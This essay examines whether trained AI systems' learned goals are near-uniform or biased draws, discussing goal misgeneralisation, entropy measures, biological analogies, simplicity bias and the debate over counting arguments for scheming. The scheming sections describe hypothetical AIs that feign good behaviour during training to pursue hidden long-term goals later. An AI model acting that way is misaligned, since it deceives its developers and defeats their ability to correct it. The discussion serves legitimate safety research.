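# Are the values a learning process lands on random, or heavily biased toward a few?

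## What it means for a learned value to be random or biased

Machine learning produces a system by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, the weights, until the system's behaviour scores well on a set of training cases. Those cases determine what counts as good behaviour where they apply, but they can leave open how the system will behave elsewhere and what goal it pursues, if any. A learned goal, or learned value, is what a trained system's choices tend to bring about, including in situations that training did not cover. Many different goals could often have produced the same good behaviour in training. AI safety researchers want to know how a system comes to have one of them rather than another, because this affects how often training produces a system that pursues something its designers did not want. If we treat the learned goal as a draw from the possible candidates, the draw is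 near-uniform when every candidate is about equally likely and concentrated when a few have most of the probability.

### One reward, several goals

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights so that actions leading to reward become more frequent. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. An agent that does well on these levels may have learned to get the coin, to go right, or to reach the wall, since all three goals lead to the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally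 ignored it and kept running.

This is underdetermination: several goals fit the training record equally well and differ only elsewhere. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give it a formal definition. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does given what it observes. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected score. Let M be a training environment and S the set of distributions, roughly the kinds of situation, that training includes. Then M with S is ambiguous between two utility functions U and Ũ if:

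for every σ in S, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies in M under σ.

In the coin case, S contains only levels with the coin at the right. *CoinRun* (2023) explains that the definition applies because, on such levels, a reward for touching the coin is identical to a reward for first reaching the right-hand end, so the same policies are best for both.

Ambiguity does harm only if the two goals conflict badly in some situation outside S. Friedl and colleagues require that every policy that is best for Ũ does very poorly by U in that situation. This happens when the coin is in the middle of the level. Touching the coin ends the level, so a policy that is best for going right has to avoid it. Researchers call situations unlike those seen in training "out of distribution", and an agent that stays competent in them while pursuing the wrong goal exhibits goal misgeneralisation.

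The same structure appears outside video games. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

They prove a lemma from this definition. If a training procedure may output any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a badly diverging Ũ, then the procedure may output an agent that pursues Ũ out of distribution. Here "may" means only that the outcome is possible. The lemma would hold whether training produced wrong goals half the time or once in a billion runs, and it would fail for a procedure that never produced them. Which of these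 cases occurs depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training data is not exactly ambiguous. In another of the games that Langosco and colleagues used, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key in sight was a good but imperfect way to earn reward. "Collect keys" and "open chests" have slightly different optimal policies in those levels, but they are still hard to tell apart from the training record.

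### Weights, behaviour and goals

A draw is uniform only relative to a particular set of possibilities. For a trained system, that set could be its possible weights, behaviours or goals. Training adjusts the weights, which determine the system's input-output behaviour in every situation, including those not covered in training. Observers then describe that behaviour as pursuit of a goal. A draw that is uniform at one of these three levels can be very uneven at the next.

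In one toy example, a system has four weights, a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1, which makes 16 settings. Unless a and b are both 1, c and d have no effect and the system runs to the right. If a and b are both 1, c and d determine which of three ways the system fetches the coin.

| Weights (a b c d) | Number of settings | Behaviour | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b not both 1 | 12 | A: run right, ignoring the coin | go right |
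| 1 1 0 0 and 1 1 0 1 | 2 | B: take the shortest path to the coin | get the coin |
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | C: take the upper platforms to the coin | get the coin |
| 1 1 1 1 | 1 | D: let the enemies pass, then go to the coin | get the coin |

Suppose all four behaviours earn full reward when the coin lies at the right-hand end. If one of the 16 settings is picked at random, the system has the goal "go right" with probability 12/16, or three quarters. The probability is one quarter if one of the four behaviours is picked at random instead, and one half if a goal is. The principle of indifference gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them, but someone must first choose whether to apply it to settings, behaviours or goals.

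Behaviour A is common in the toy because it leaves two weights idle, and idle weights can take any value. Something similar happens in real networks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies an imaginary learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data, with no preference for simplicity. If a small network can fit the data, a large one can reproduce the small network's function in an enormous number of ways, and these make up far more of the fitting settings than the solutions that do badly on new data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises earlier work in which some functions were orders of magnitude more likely than others to arise from random weights. Practical training does not sample weights this way, however, and researchers dispute how closely its results match those of random sampling.

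A network's goals can't be read directly, as its weights can, so they have to be inferred from its behaviour. Two goals count as different only if they call for different behaviour in some situation. Getting the coin and going right are therefore two goals, while rewards of 10 and 20 for the coin amount to the same one. Some behaviour serves no recognisable goal, so Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path across a grid, that either an agent was heading for some square or a fixed rule with no destination produced the path. They gave "agent" a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to where the target used to be, and about 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible goals before any behaviour is observed, and they concede that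 a useful one is generally hard to define. On a small grid the possible goals are just the squares, but there is no such ready-made list for an assistant that talks to people about everything.

### Measuring concentration

Between a perfectly even draw and a certain outcome lies a whole range, and a number helps. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy of the distribution in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

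and the effective number of outcomes is 2^H. Ecologists use the same quantity for the diversity of species. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) interprets it as the number of types in an imaginary collection that is just as diverse but perfectly balanced.

The behaviours in the toy system have probabilities 3/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16 when the weights are random. Their contributions to the entropy are about 0.311, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25, so H is about 1.19 bits and the effective number is about 2.28. The uneven map therefore has four possible behaviours but roughly the variety of a map with two and a quarter equally likely ones. If each behaviour took four of the 16 settings, H would be exactly 2 bits and the effective number would be 4.

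The effective number does not show which outcomes are likely. In the toy example, random weights and random behaviours both give an effective number of about 1.75 goals, but they favour opposite goals.

It is also one of a family. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) sets out the general form, the Hill number of order q:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

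Order 0 counts every outcome that can occur, order 1 (taken as a limit) is 2^H, and higher orders give more weight to the common outcomes. For the toy system, the values at orders 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 2.28 and 1.71. The gap can be much wider for a learner that lands on one goal half the time and otherwise picks evenly among a million others. Its effective number of goals is about 2,000 at order 1 and about 4 at order 2. Both figures are correct, so a researcher could, consciously or not, choose the one that suits their conclusion. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) notes this danger for measures of this kind. Also reporting the probability of the most common outcome is safer in such cases.

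### The same problem in biology

Much of the useful vocabulary comes from evolutionary biologists, who have their own version of the problem. A genotype is the inherited sequence, such as a stretch of DNA. A phenotype is the form or trait it produces, and the genotype-phenotype map specifies which phenotype each genotype produces. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, use "genotype" broadly enough to include the weights of a gene regulatory network, which measure how strongly genes act on one another. The weights of a trained neural network relate to its behaviour much as a genotype relates to its phenotype.

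A phenotype's neutral set is all the genotypes that produce it. For a neural network, a function's neutral set is all the weight settings that compute it. In the toy system, behaviour A's neutral set has 12 members. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) use the term "phenotype bias" when neutral sets differ greatly in size, so that random mutation produces some phenotypes far more often than others.

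Redundancy alone is not bias. RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, has four letters, so there are 4^L sequences of length L. Mohanty and colleagues cite an estimate that these fold into only about 1.8^L different structures. At 100 letters, that is an average of more than 10^34 sequences per structure. The average would be the same whether the sequences were spread evenly or unevenly across the structures, so biologists had to examine the maps from sequence to structure to find out which was true.

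Genotypes also change without any visible effect. Neutral drift is random change within a neutral set, which selection neither favours nor opposes. In the toy system, suppose each mutation flips one weight. No single flip from 0000 changes the behaviour, but after b flips, giving 0100, flipping a leads to behaviour B. If c had also flipped before a, flipping a would have led to behaviour C instead. Two systems that behave identically can therefore differ in which new behaviours a single mutation can produce.

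Biologists care whether variation is biased because selection can only act on variants that arise. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) describes a long-standing and often unstated assumption that variation is largely isotropic, meaning that it favours no particular direction. If so, selection supplies all the direction in evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised this view, and the paper argues that genotype-phenotype maps are a major source of biased variation, though the bias need not favour what benefits the organism. In a trained system, reward plays roughly the role of selection, so the question is what kinds of candidates arise for it to act on. The parallel is limited because mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, calculates at each step which small change to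 the weights would improve the score.

### Random as unpredictable, random as even

Much of the disagreement about whether learned values are "random" can come from different uses of the word. Wagner (2012), in *The Role of Randomness in Darwinian Evolution*, considers a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. In everyday speech, something about this coin is not random, but in probability theory it is as random as any other coin, though unfair. Wagner proposes calling something random or non-random only relative to a stated expectation. For a learned goal, this means stating which candidate goals we would expect to be equally likely.

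Eagle's *Probability and Randomness* distinguishes a random process, which involves genuine chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly series of results. If someone rolls two dice repeatedly and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else, the process is pure chance, but the record is nearly all zeros, and its effective number of outcomes is about 1.14. Training also has chance steps, such as setting the starting weights and ordering the examples, but that alone doesn't show how widely the results spread.

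Biologists ask what would happen if evolution ran again from the start. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reviews cases in which unpredictable mutations nonetheless led to repeatable outcomes. Training can be rerun with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and if nothing else changes, the differences between runs show the effect of chance. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six such runs of a speech recogniser. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from the collection used in training, but spread over 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed that did best on the familiar collection did worst on the unfamiliar one. The coin-game agents of Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, behaved consistently across seeds. In both cases, training did not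 determine how the system should behave on unfamiliar inputs, but only the speech recogniser's results varied widely between runs.

A result can also be unpredictable even if it never varies between runs. Suppose a laboratory trains a new kind of agent a hundred times and gets the same goal each time. Nobody could predict that goal before the first run, but after a few runs the laboratory could predict the rest. If training had instead picked almost uniformly from thousands of goals, the first run would have given almost no information about the second.

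## The argument from counting possible goals

A counting argument is an inference from "more possible goals are of kind X" to "training will probably produce kind X". If training draws a goal almost evenly from the candidates that fit its record, we should expect the most numerous kind. The most debated version concerns schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out a strict form of the argument and a hazy one, and relies mainly on the hazy one.

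### A strict version and a hazy one

Carlsmith starts from an AI that already has goals, knows that it is in training and earns high reward, and asks which goals it would have. Suppose its developers reward it for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training rewards results. An AI that wants gold coins within the episode will do well, and so will one that wants something closely tied to them, or wants the reward itself. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time may do just as well. It could collect coins because poor performance would lead training to change its goal, and turn to paperclips once nobody can stop it. Staples or happiness would do in place of paperclips. The strict counting argument runs:

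1. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to advance them.
3. So more of the possible high-reward AIs are schemers than are not.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The move from 3 to 4 is the step that needs a near-uniform draw. Let N_S be the number of possible high-reward AIs that are schemers, and w_S the average probability that training produces any particular one of them. Let N_O and w_O be the same quantities for the others. Then

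P(schemer) / P(other) = (N_S / N_O) × (w_S / w_O)

Premise 3 makes the first ratio large. If goals are drawn uniformly, the second ratio is exactly 1, so the count alone determines the result. But if training favours the less numerous kind strongly enough, the second ratio can cancel the first, however large it is. Carlsmith considers a uniform draw the most natural reading of the inference but doubts that it is a good approximation. He also notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so comparing how numerous two kinds of goals are requires a measure (a rule for assigning sizes to sets of goals).

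His analogy is Bob choosing where to eat. The city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob much prefers Mexican food, that ratio is a poor guide to where he'll eat. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might reasonably spread their probability evenly across cuisines instead of restaurants.

Carlsmith also asks how much a lopsided count matters given the power of training. For illustration, he supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of remaining goals, a hundred steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may take more than a million. This works only if training favours non-schemers in some way. If schemers and non-schemers earned the same reward and nothing else favoured either, more steps would not change the ratio. Carlsmith thinks a difference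 is plausible, because a schemer has to spend effort working out when to deceive.

The hazy counting argument, which moves him more, has only two steps:

1. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, without some further reason to think that training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

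In the hazy argument, the count only helps to single out scheming as a possibility worth taking seriously. An AI might also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because it requires one odd goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and wonders whether it moves him partly because people around him talk about scheming so much. The argument still depends on a weak form of the assumption about the draw, that training does not strongly favour non-schemers.

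Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model on long, varied, real-world tasks. In his summary of the report, he writes that even a vague sense that many goals lead to scheming is cause for alarm, given how little anyone knows about training.

### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training cases and badly on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new cases, but one that overfits can do almost anything on them. So there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, and by the logic of the strict argument, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

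Their example is adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, such problems, and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. Any assignment of answers to problems, right or wrong, counts as a function, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Of these, 19,999^99,999,008 give the right answers on all 992 training problems.

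A function picked uniformly at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. Belrose and Pope found the share of functions that get more than half of them right too small for standard software to compute, but an upper bound is easy to calculate. With n remaining problems, there are at most 2^n possible sets of problems that a function gets right. Each set that includes at least half of the problems has a probability of at most 19,999^(−n/2). Multiplying these two numbers shows that the share is less than one in 10^184,000,000.

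Real networks trained on those 992 problems do generalise. Caballero and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* to forecast how a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, improves at addition as its training set grows. They averaged each result over more than 1,000 random seeds, so a lucky run cannot explain the generalisation. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though they can compute more functions and so have more ways to go wrong.

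One might object that the count includes functions no network of ordinary size could compute. A typical function in the count takes about 179 megabytes to write down, so a network whose weights take up less space cannot compute most of them, however it is trained. Perhaps networks generalise only because they are too small to compute the bad solutions.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, showed that bad solutions exist by searching for them on purpose. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did about as well as chance on a further set. In one task where guessing gives 50%, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while the poisoned networks stayed below 53%. The bad solutions are often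 close to the good ones in the space of weights, yet ordinary training does not land on them. The experiment doesn't show how much of that space they fill, because a deliberate search can find solutions that are very rare.

Together, these results rule out the idea that training picks functions almost uniformly at random. They are less direct evidence about goals, because the new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' coin game also stayed competent on new levels, but they pursued the wrong goal. A strong bias toward orderly functions may still leave an agent with "go right" instead of "get the coin", since both rules are orderly.

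### Chords, dice and indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the failure to the principle of indifference. The principle works for dice and coins only because people make them to land on each side equally often. If we list a die's possible resting positions by angle instead of by face, indifference predicts that it will often come to rest on a corner, which it almost never does. A very coarse list also gives wrong answers. If we list only two possibilities, that an event happens or that it doesn't, indifference gives every event a probability of one half.

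The standard illustration is a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius r, with its corners on the circle. If a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is chosen at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

Suppose first that we pick the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than the side only if its other end falls on the arc between the two remaining corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3.

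We could instead pick a radius, then a random distance along it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius at that point. The triangle's sides are r/2 from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer. Half of the possible distances are below r/2, so the probability that the chord is longer than a side is 1/2.

Or we could pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The point then has to fall inside a circle of radius r/2. That circle's area is π(r/2)², a quarter of πr², so the probability is 1/4.

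Each method draws evenly over something, and someone could build a device that follows any of them. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until we know how the chord is produced. The toy system with four weights had the same ambiguity, because we could draw evenly over weights, behaviours or goals.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is false, and they quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who describes this as probably the dominant response to such paradoxes. In his reply to them, Carlsmith asked what should replace it. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give each resident a probability of about one in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to produce murderers evenly. A critic who rejects indifference altogether needs to explain why that answer seems right and why the same reasoning should support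 no conclusion at all about schemers. Indifference is easier to apply to the town, however, because there is a ready-made list of residents but not of possible goals.

### Whether goals are basic enough to count

Huemer himself restricts the principle of indifference instead of dropping it. He argues that if one variable explains another, we should apply indifference to the one that explains the other. This could save the argument from counting goals while still blocking the parody, provided that an AI's goal explains its behaviour and not the other way round.

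Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. It treats an AI as having a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever goal is in the slot. If the goal is replaced, the same engine works out how to achieve the new one. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is a description people may find useful for summarizing those habits.

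They argue in part that an engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and cannot take the shortcuts that a single task allows. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts.

They also argue that an explicit inner objective might not determine what a system does. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many possible surgical plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They suggest that searching through more plans would lead the planner to ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than make it scheme to prevent lawsuits.

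A third argument builds on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's observation that where small black dots are nearly always flies, natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think it is a problem for the idea of a precise inner goal. They hold that evolution and training need only produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

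That last step is too quick, because underdetermination becomes a question about behaviour when the surroundings change. If someone rolls black pellets past the frogs, a frog that snaps at anything small and dark will behave differently from one that snaps only at flies. One commenter on the essay made a similar point about people, citing fertility rates of 0.78 births per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Evolution shaped human behaviour in surroundings where that behaviour led to children, and in new surroundings it often does not.

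Carlsmith objected that explicit goals clearly explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go to New York and can see how the ticket gets him there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a thin sense, but argued that an AI that plans as strategically as a person would have goals in a fuller sense. He added that people can scheme without a neat goal slot. Belrose and Pope's side later described the attack on goal realism as a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference, and said they had not meant to deny that some AIs have goals.

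Huemer's rule may favour counting a network's weights rather than its goals or behaviour. The weights determine how the network behaves and underlie whatever goals it has, so they seem more basic than either.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Counting settings of the weights changes the prediction about addition. Evan Hubinger, whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith cites, replied that the parody counts the wrong things, because many more networks compute a simple function than compute a complicated one.

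Suppose a network's weights amount to 1,000 bits, the rule for addition uses 100 of them, and a table of the training answers uses 600. The rule leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 settings implement it. The table leaves 400 bits, which determine the answers to everything else, so the networks that memorise have 2^400 settings in total. Choosing a setting uniformly at random would produce the rule about 2^500 times as often as a memorising network, even though the rule is a single function and the memorising networks may compute as many as 2^400 different ones. Failure to overfit therefore does not refute every counting argument.

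The researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, applied the same reasoning to goals. A list of arbitrary goals beginning with "aardvark" and "abacus" is far longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". A specification that leaves the goal blank is also shorter than one that fills it in, and whatever bits happen to be in the blank become the goal. Byrnes regards counting and simplicity as two descriptions of one argument. He also answers the objection that random networks hardly ever have the ability to deceive over long periods, by saying that the argument concerns powerful AIs, which have already gained that ability through training. He accepts that counting gives negligible evidence about systems for which scheming is out of the question, including the coin-game agents.

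Another commenter asked what counting contributes once the candidates aren't equally likely. We can infer from the number of losing tickets in a lottery that a given ticket will probably lose, because every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, a guess near 0.6 for its bias is very probably close, even though most possible guesses are wrong. The corrected argument therefore depends on what share of the weight settings that earn high reward belongs to schemers. Nobody has measured that share or derived it from theory. The 1,000-bit example works because we stipulated how many bits each solution uses, and we have no comparable figure for wanting paperclips or wanting to be helpful.

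### What the failure to overfit shows about schemers

In a different reply, one commenter pointed out that training networks well is not trivial, and that early attempts probably overfitted until people found techniques to prevent it. Before those techniques existed, people would have been right to expect overfitting. Researchers today may be in the same position with scheming, and it is unfair to cite a solved problem as proof that there was never a reason to worry.

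A sceptic might answer that techniques do not fully explain generalisation, since even the imaginary learner of Madhow and Wang tends to generalise when the network is large. But the reply does identify an important difference between overfitting and scheming. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on problems they have held back, then change the method and try again. A schemer would behave well on such tests, as Carlsmith stresses, so trial and error might not reveal the fault. If a powerful schemer could do irreversible damage, researchers might also have few chances to try again.

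Carlsmith's reply separates two claims that the parody could support. The first is that hazy reasoning is unsound because it would have led people to give overfitting substantial weight. He agrees that it would have, but sees nothing wrong with that. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. If we guessed that he spent his free afternoon at the cinema and then learned that he played golf, that would not show our guess was foolish. It would also tell us little about whether he later ate at one of the city's 1,000 Chinese restaurants or one of its 100 Mexican ones.

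The other claim is that networks' failure to overfit is evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular. Carlsmith finds this more interesting, but it requires a property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on old and new cases isn't such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity is a natural candidate, but some people argue that it favours schemers. Carlsmith agrees that good direct evidence about what training favours would make the counting argument matter much less. He also notes that the essay omits arguments about the path training takes, such as the argument that an AI might pick up a long-term goal early, before it understands that it is in training.

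### From all possible minds to the ones training reaches

Some writers make a broader claim than Carlsmith's, about the space of all possible minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, stresses how vast this space is, with 2^1,000,000 possible minds a million bits in size. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges attacks this reasoning, comparing it to that of creationists who count the possible proteins, note that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one that does.

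But evolution does not search all proteins at random. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so a few changes can turn one into the other, even though either would be very hard to find from scratch. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human-produced data, and that we should ask which paths through the space are reachable.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers doom from the size of the whole space. It is weaker against the strict counting argument, which considers only AIs that earn high reward. A search that moves in small steps from human data can still reach a point where several goals fit the record. Gyges also accepts that incautious developers could cause a disaster.

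In an online exchange in May 2026, a post about Bertrand's chords compared counting goals to judging the size of countries on a flat map, where Greenland can look almost as large as Africa. A critic replied that there may be no single correct way to list possible goals, but that under almost any reasonable one, friendly goals are rare unless someone deliberately builds them in. In the critic's example, if a gigantic transformer's weights were set at random, some tiny fraction of the settings might yield a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

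The author accepted that this was a more reasonable starting point, but answered that the same reasoning fails in biology. The author suggested that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and that most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet evolution reliably produces clever animals with legs, because legs are useful. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours friendliness as reliably as evolution favours legs, and only studying the selection process can settle the question. The author still allowed that counting provides some evidence, and more of it when the thing counted is closer to how training works.

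The critic illustrated how much depends on that process with numbers made up on the spot. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly was put at about one in 10^9999. It rose to perhaps 20% for a network built from a model that has learned to predict human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The critic said that nearly all the work is figuring out how the details of training change the initial odds.

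### What survives on each side

The defenders are still right that high reward alone does not exclude schemers. If an AI can scheme and many goals would give it a reason to, anyone confident that training will avoid this outcome has to identify something in training that prevents it. But as the critics point out, the number of goals does not by itself imply any probability. The strict argument works only if training draws almost uniformly from the things being counted, and the evidence from addition shows that such an assumption can be wrong by a factor with millions of digits.

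However, rejecting an argument that scheming is likely does not show that it is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody cannot support that figure by itself, so they also briefly cite known biases of neural networks, such as a tendency to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes.

The two published estimates, 25% and 0.1%, are close together relative to the size of a large goal count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every alternative, a ratio Carlsmith invented. For the probability of a schemer to be 25%, training would have to make each schemer-like goal about 4 × 10^30 times less likely than a typical alternative. For 0.1%, the factor would be about 10^33. Both factors are very far from a uniform draw, but they differ by a factor of only about 330, and counting goals couldn't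 show which estimate is right.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the risk of deceptive AI without counting possible goals. It identifies harmful long-term aims arising from goal misgeneralisation as the most uncertain of the factors that could together lead to such an AI.

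## Mathematical reasons for a bias towards simple outcomes

Counting the possible goals does not show which ones training favours. Two areas of mathematics give reasons to expect simple outcomes more often than complicated ones. Algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information an individual object contains, puts an upper limit on how often random inputs to a fixed rule can produce a complicated output. Singular learning theory predicts when systems that learn by adjusting continuous weights will arrive at a simple solution rather than a more accurate one.

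### Fewer bits to get right

Suppose we feed a computer random bits and run them as a program. The chance that they begin with a particular 10-bit program is 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, while for a 100-bit program it is about one in 10^30. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Random bits begin with the shortest program for x with probability 2^−K(x), so they produce x with at least that probability. The coding theorem, a 1974 result, shows that the true probability is higher than this by at most a constant factor.

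Few systems of practical interest run arbitrary programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for a fixed map that turns each input into one output, as a network's architecture turns weights into behaviour. If P(x) is the probability that a random input produces x, then

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

where a is positive, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. The name for this pattern is simplicity bias.

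A special case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the inputs are 100 bits long, and the map produces x exactly when the first 20 bits have certain values, whatever the other 80 are. Then 2^80 of the 2^100 inputs produce x, so a random input produces x with probability 2^−20. Anyone who has the map can describe x by giving those 20 bits, so x can't be much more complex than 20 bits. An output that takes 60 bits to describe therefore can't have a probability as high as 2^−20.

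The general argument does not need inputs to divide neatly into bits that matter and bits that don't. A short program could run the map on every possible input, list the outputs with their frequencies, and give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more frequent outputs. A standard coding method needs about −log₂ P(x) bits for an output of probability P(x), so one that turns up once in 1,024 inputs gets a codeword of about 10 bits. The program and the codeword together are a complete description of x. Since K(x) is the length of the shortest description,

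K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + c

where c covers the program, including its description of the map. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(c − K(x)). The program would take far too long to run on a large map, but the argument only requires that it exist.

### When the bound applies

Because of the constant c, the most important condition is that the map must be simple compared with its typical outputs. If describing the map takes more bits than describing x, the bound does not constrain x. For instance, an enormous lookup table could assign half of all inputs to any single output, however complicated.

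A draw can be heavily concentrated on a small fraction of outcomes without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues showed this with a map from 32-bit strings to 32-bit strings. It multiplied the input by a 32 × 32 table of randomly chosen 1s and −1s, then turned each negative result into a 0 and every other result into a 1. A layer of a simple neural network does something similar. The table takes 1,024 bits to describe, far more than any output. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half the inputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. When the researchers instead built tables by repeatedly shifting a single row, simplicity bias appeared if that row was simple.

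The map must also have many more inputs than outputs. If each output came from exactly one input, all outputs would be equally likely. There must be many outputs too, because with only a few, the differences in their complexity would be too small to distinguish from the effect of the unknown constants. Dingle and colleagues add that the map must be nonlinear, since a linear map cannot favour any output.

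*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies these conditions to neural networks with random weights. The conditions are harder to meet when training starts from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. If the input is the random choices in the later training and the output is the final behaviour, the map includes the billions of weights the model started with. The map is then far from simple, and the bound allows outcomes that are complicated in general to be common if they are easy to reach from that model.

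Researchers also have to estimate K, because no program can calculate it for every x. They usually compress the output and measure the resulting size. Dingle and colleagues used a version of the Lempel–Ziv method, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. Such methods overestimate K for the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compressor treats as random. In the bound, a mainly converts the estimate into the right units. It is roughly log₂(number of outputs) divided by the highest estimated complexity. For a map with 2^40 outputs and a highest estimate of 100, a is 0.4, so 10 more units of complexity lower the upper bound on P(x) by a factor of 2^4, or 16.

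Even the exact K varies with the programming language, though only by a limited number of bits. This variation hardly matters when the complexities of two outputs differ by thousands of bits. But if those of two goals differ by only five bits, changing the language could reverse which goal counts as simpler.

### Simple outputs that are rare

The bound sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, so complicated outputs must be rare but simple ones need not be common. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but rare outputs in every map they examined. In one case they used World Bank time series, writing 1 where a series was above its own average and 0 where it was below. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as a run of 1s with a single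 0 in the middle, although both had the same low estimated complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces 0s followed by 1s, whereas a single 0 among 1s requires one very low value among high ones.

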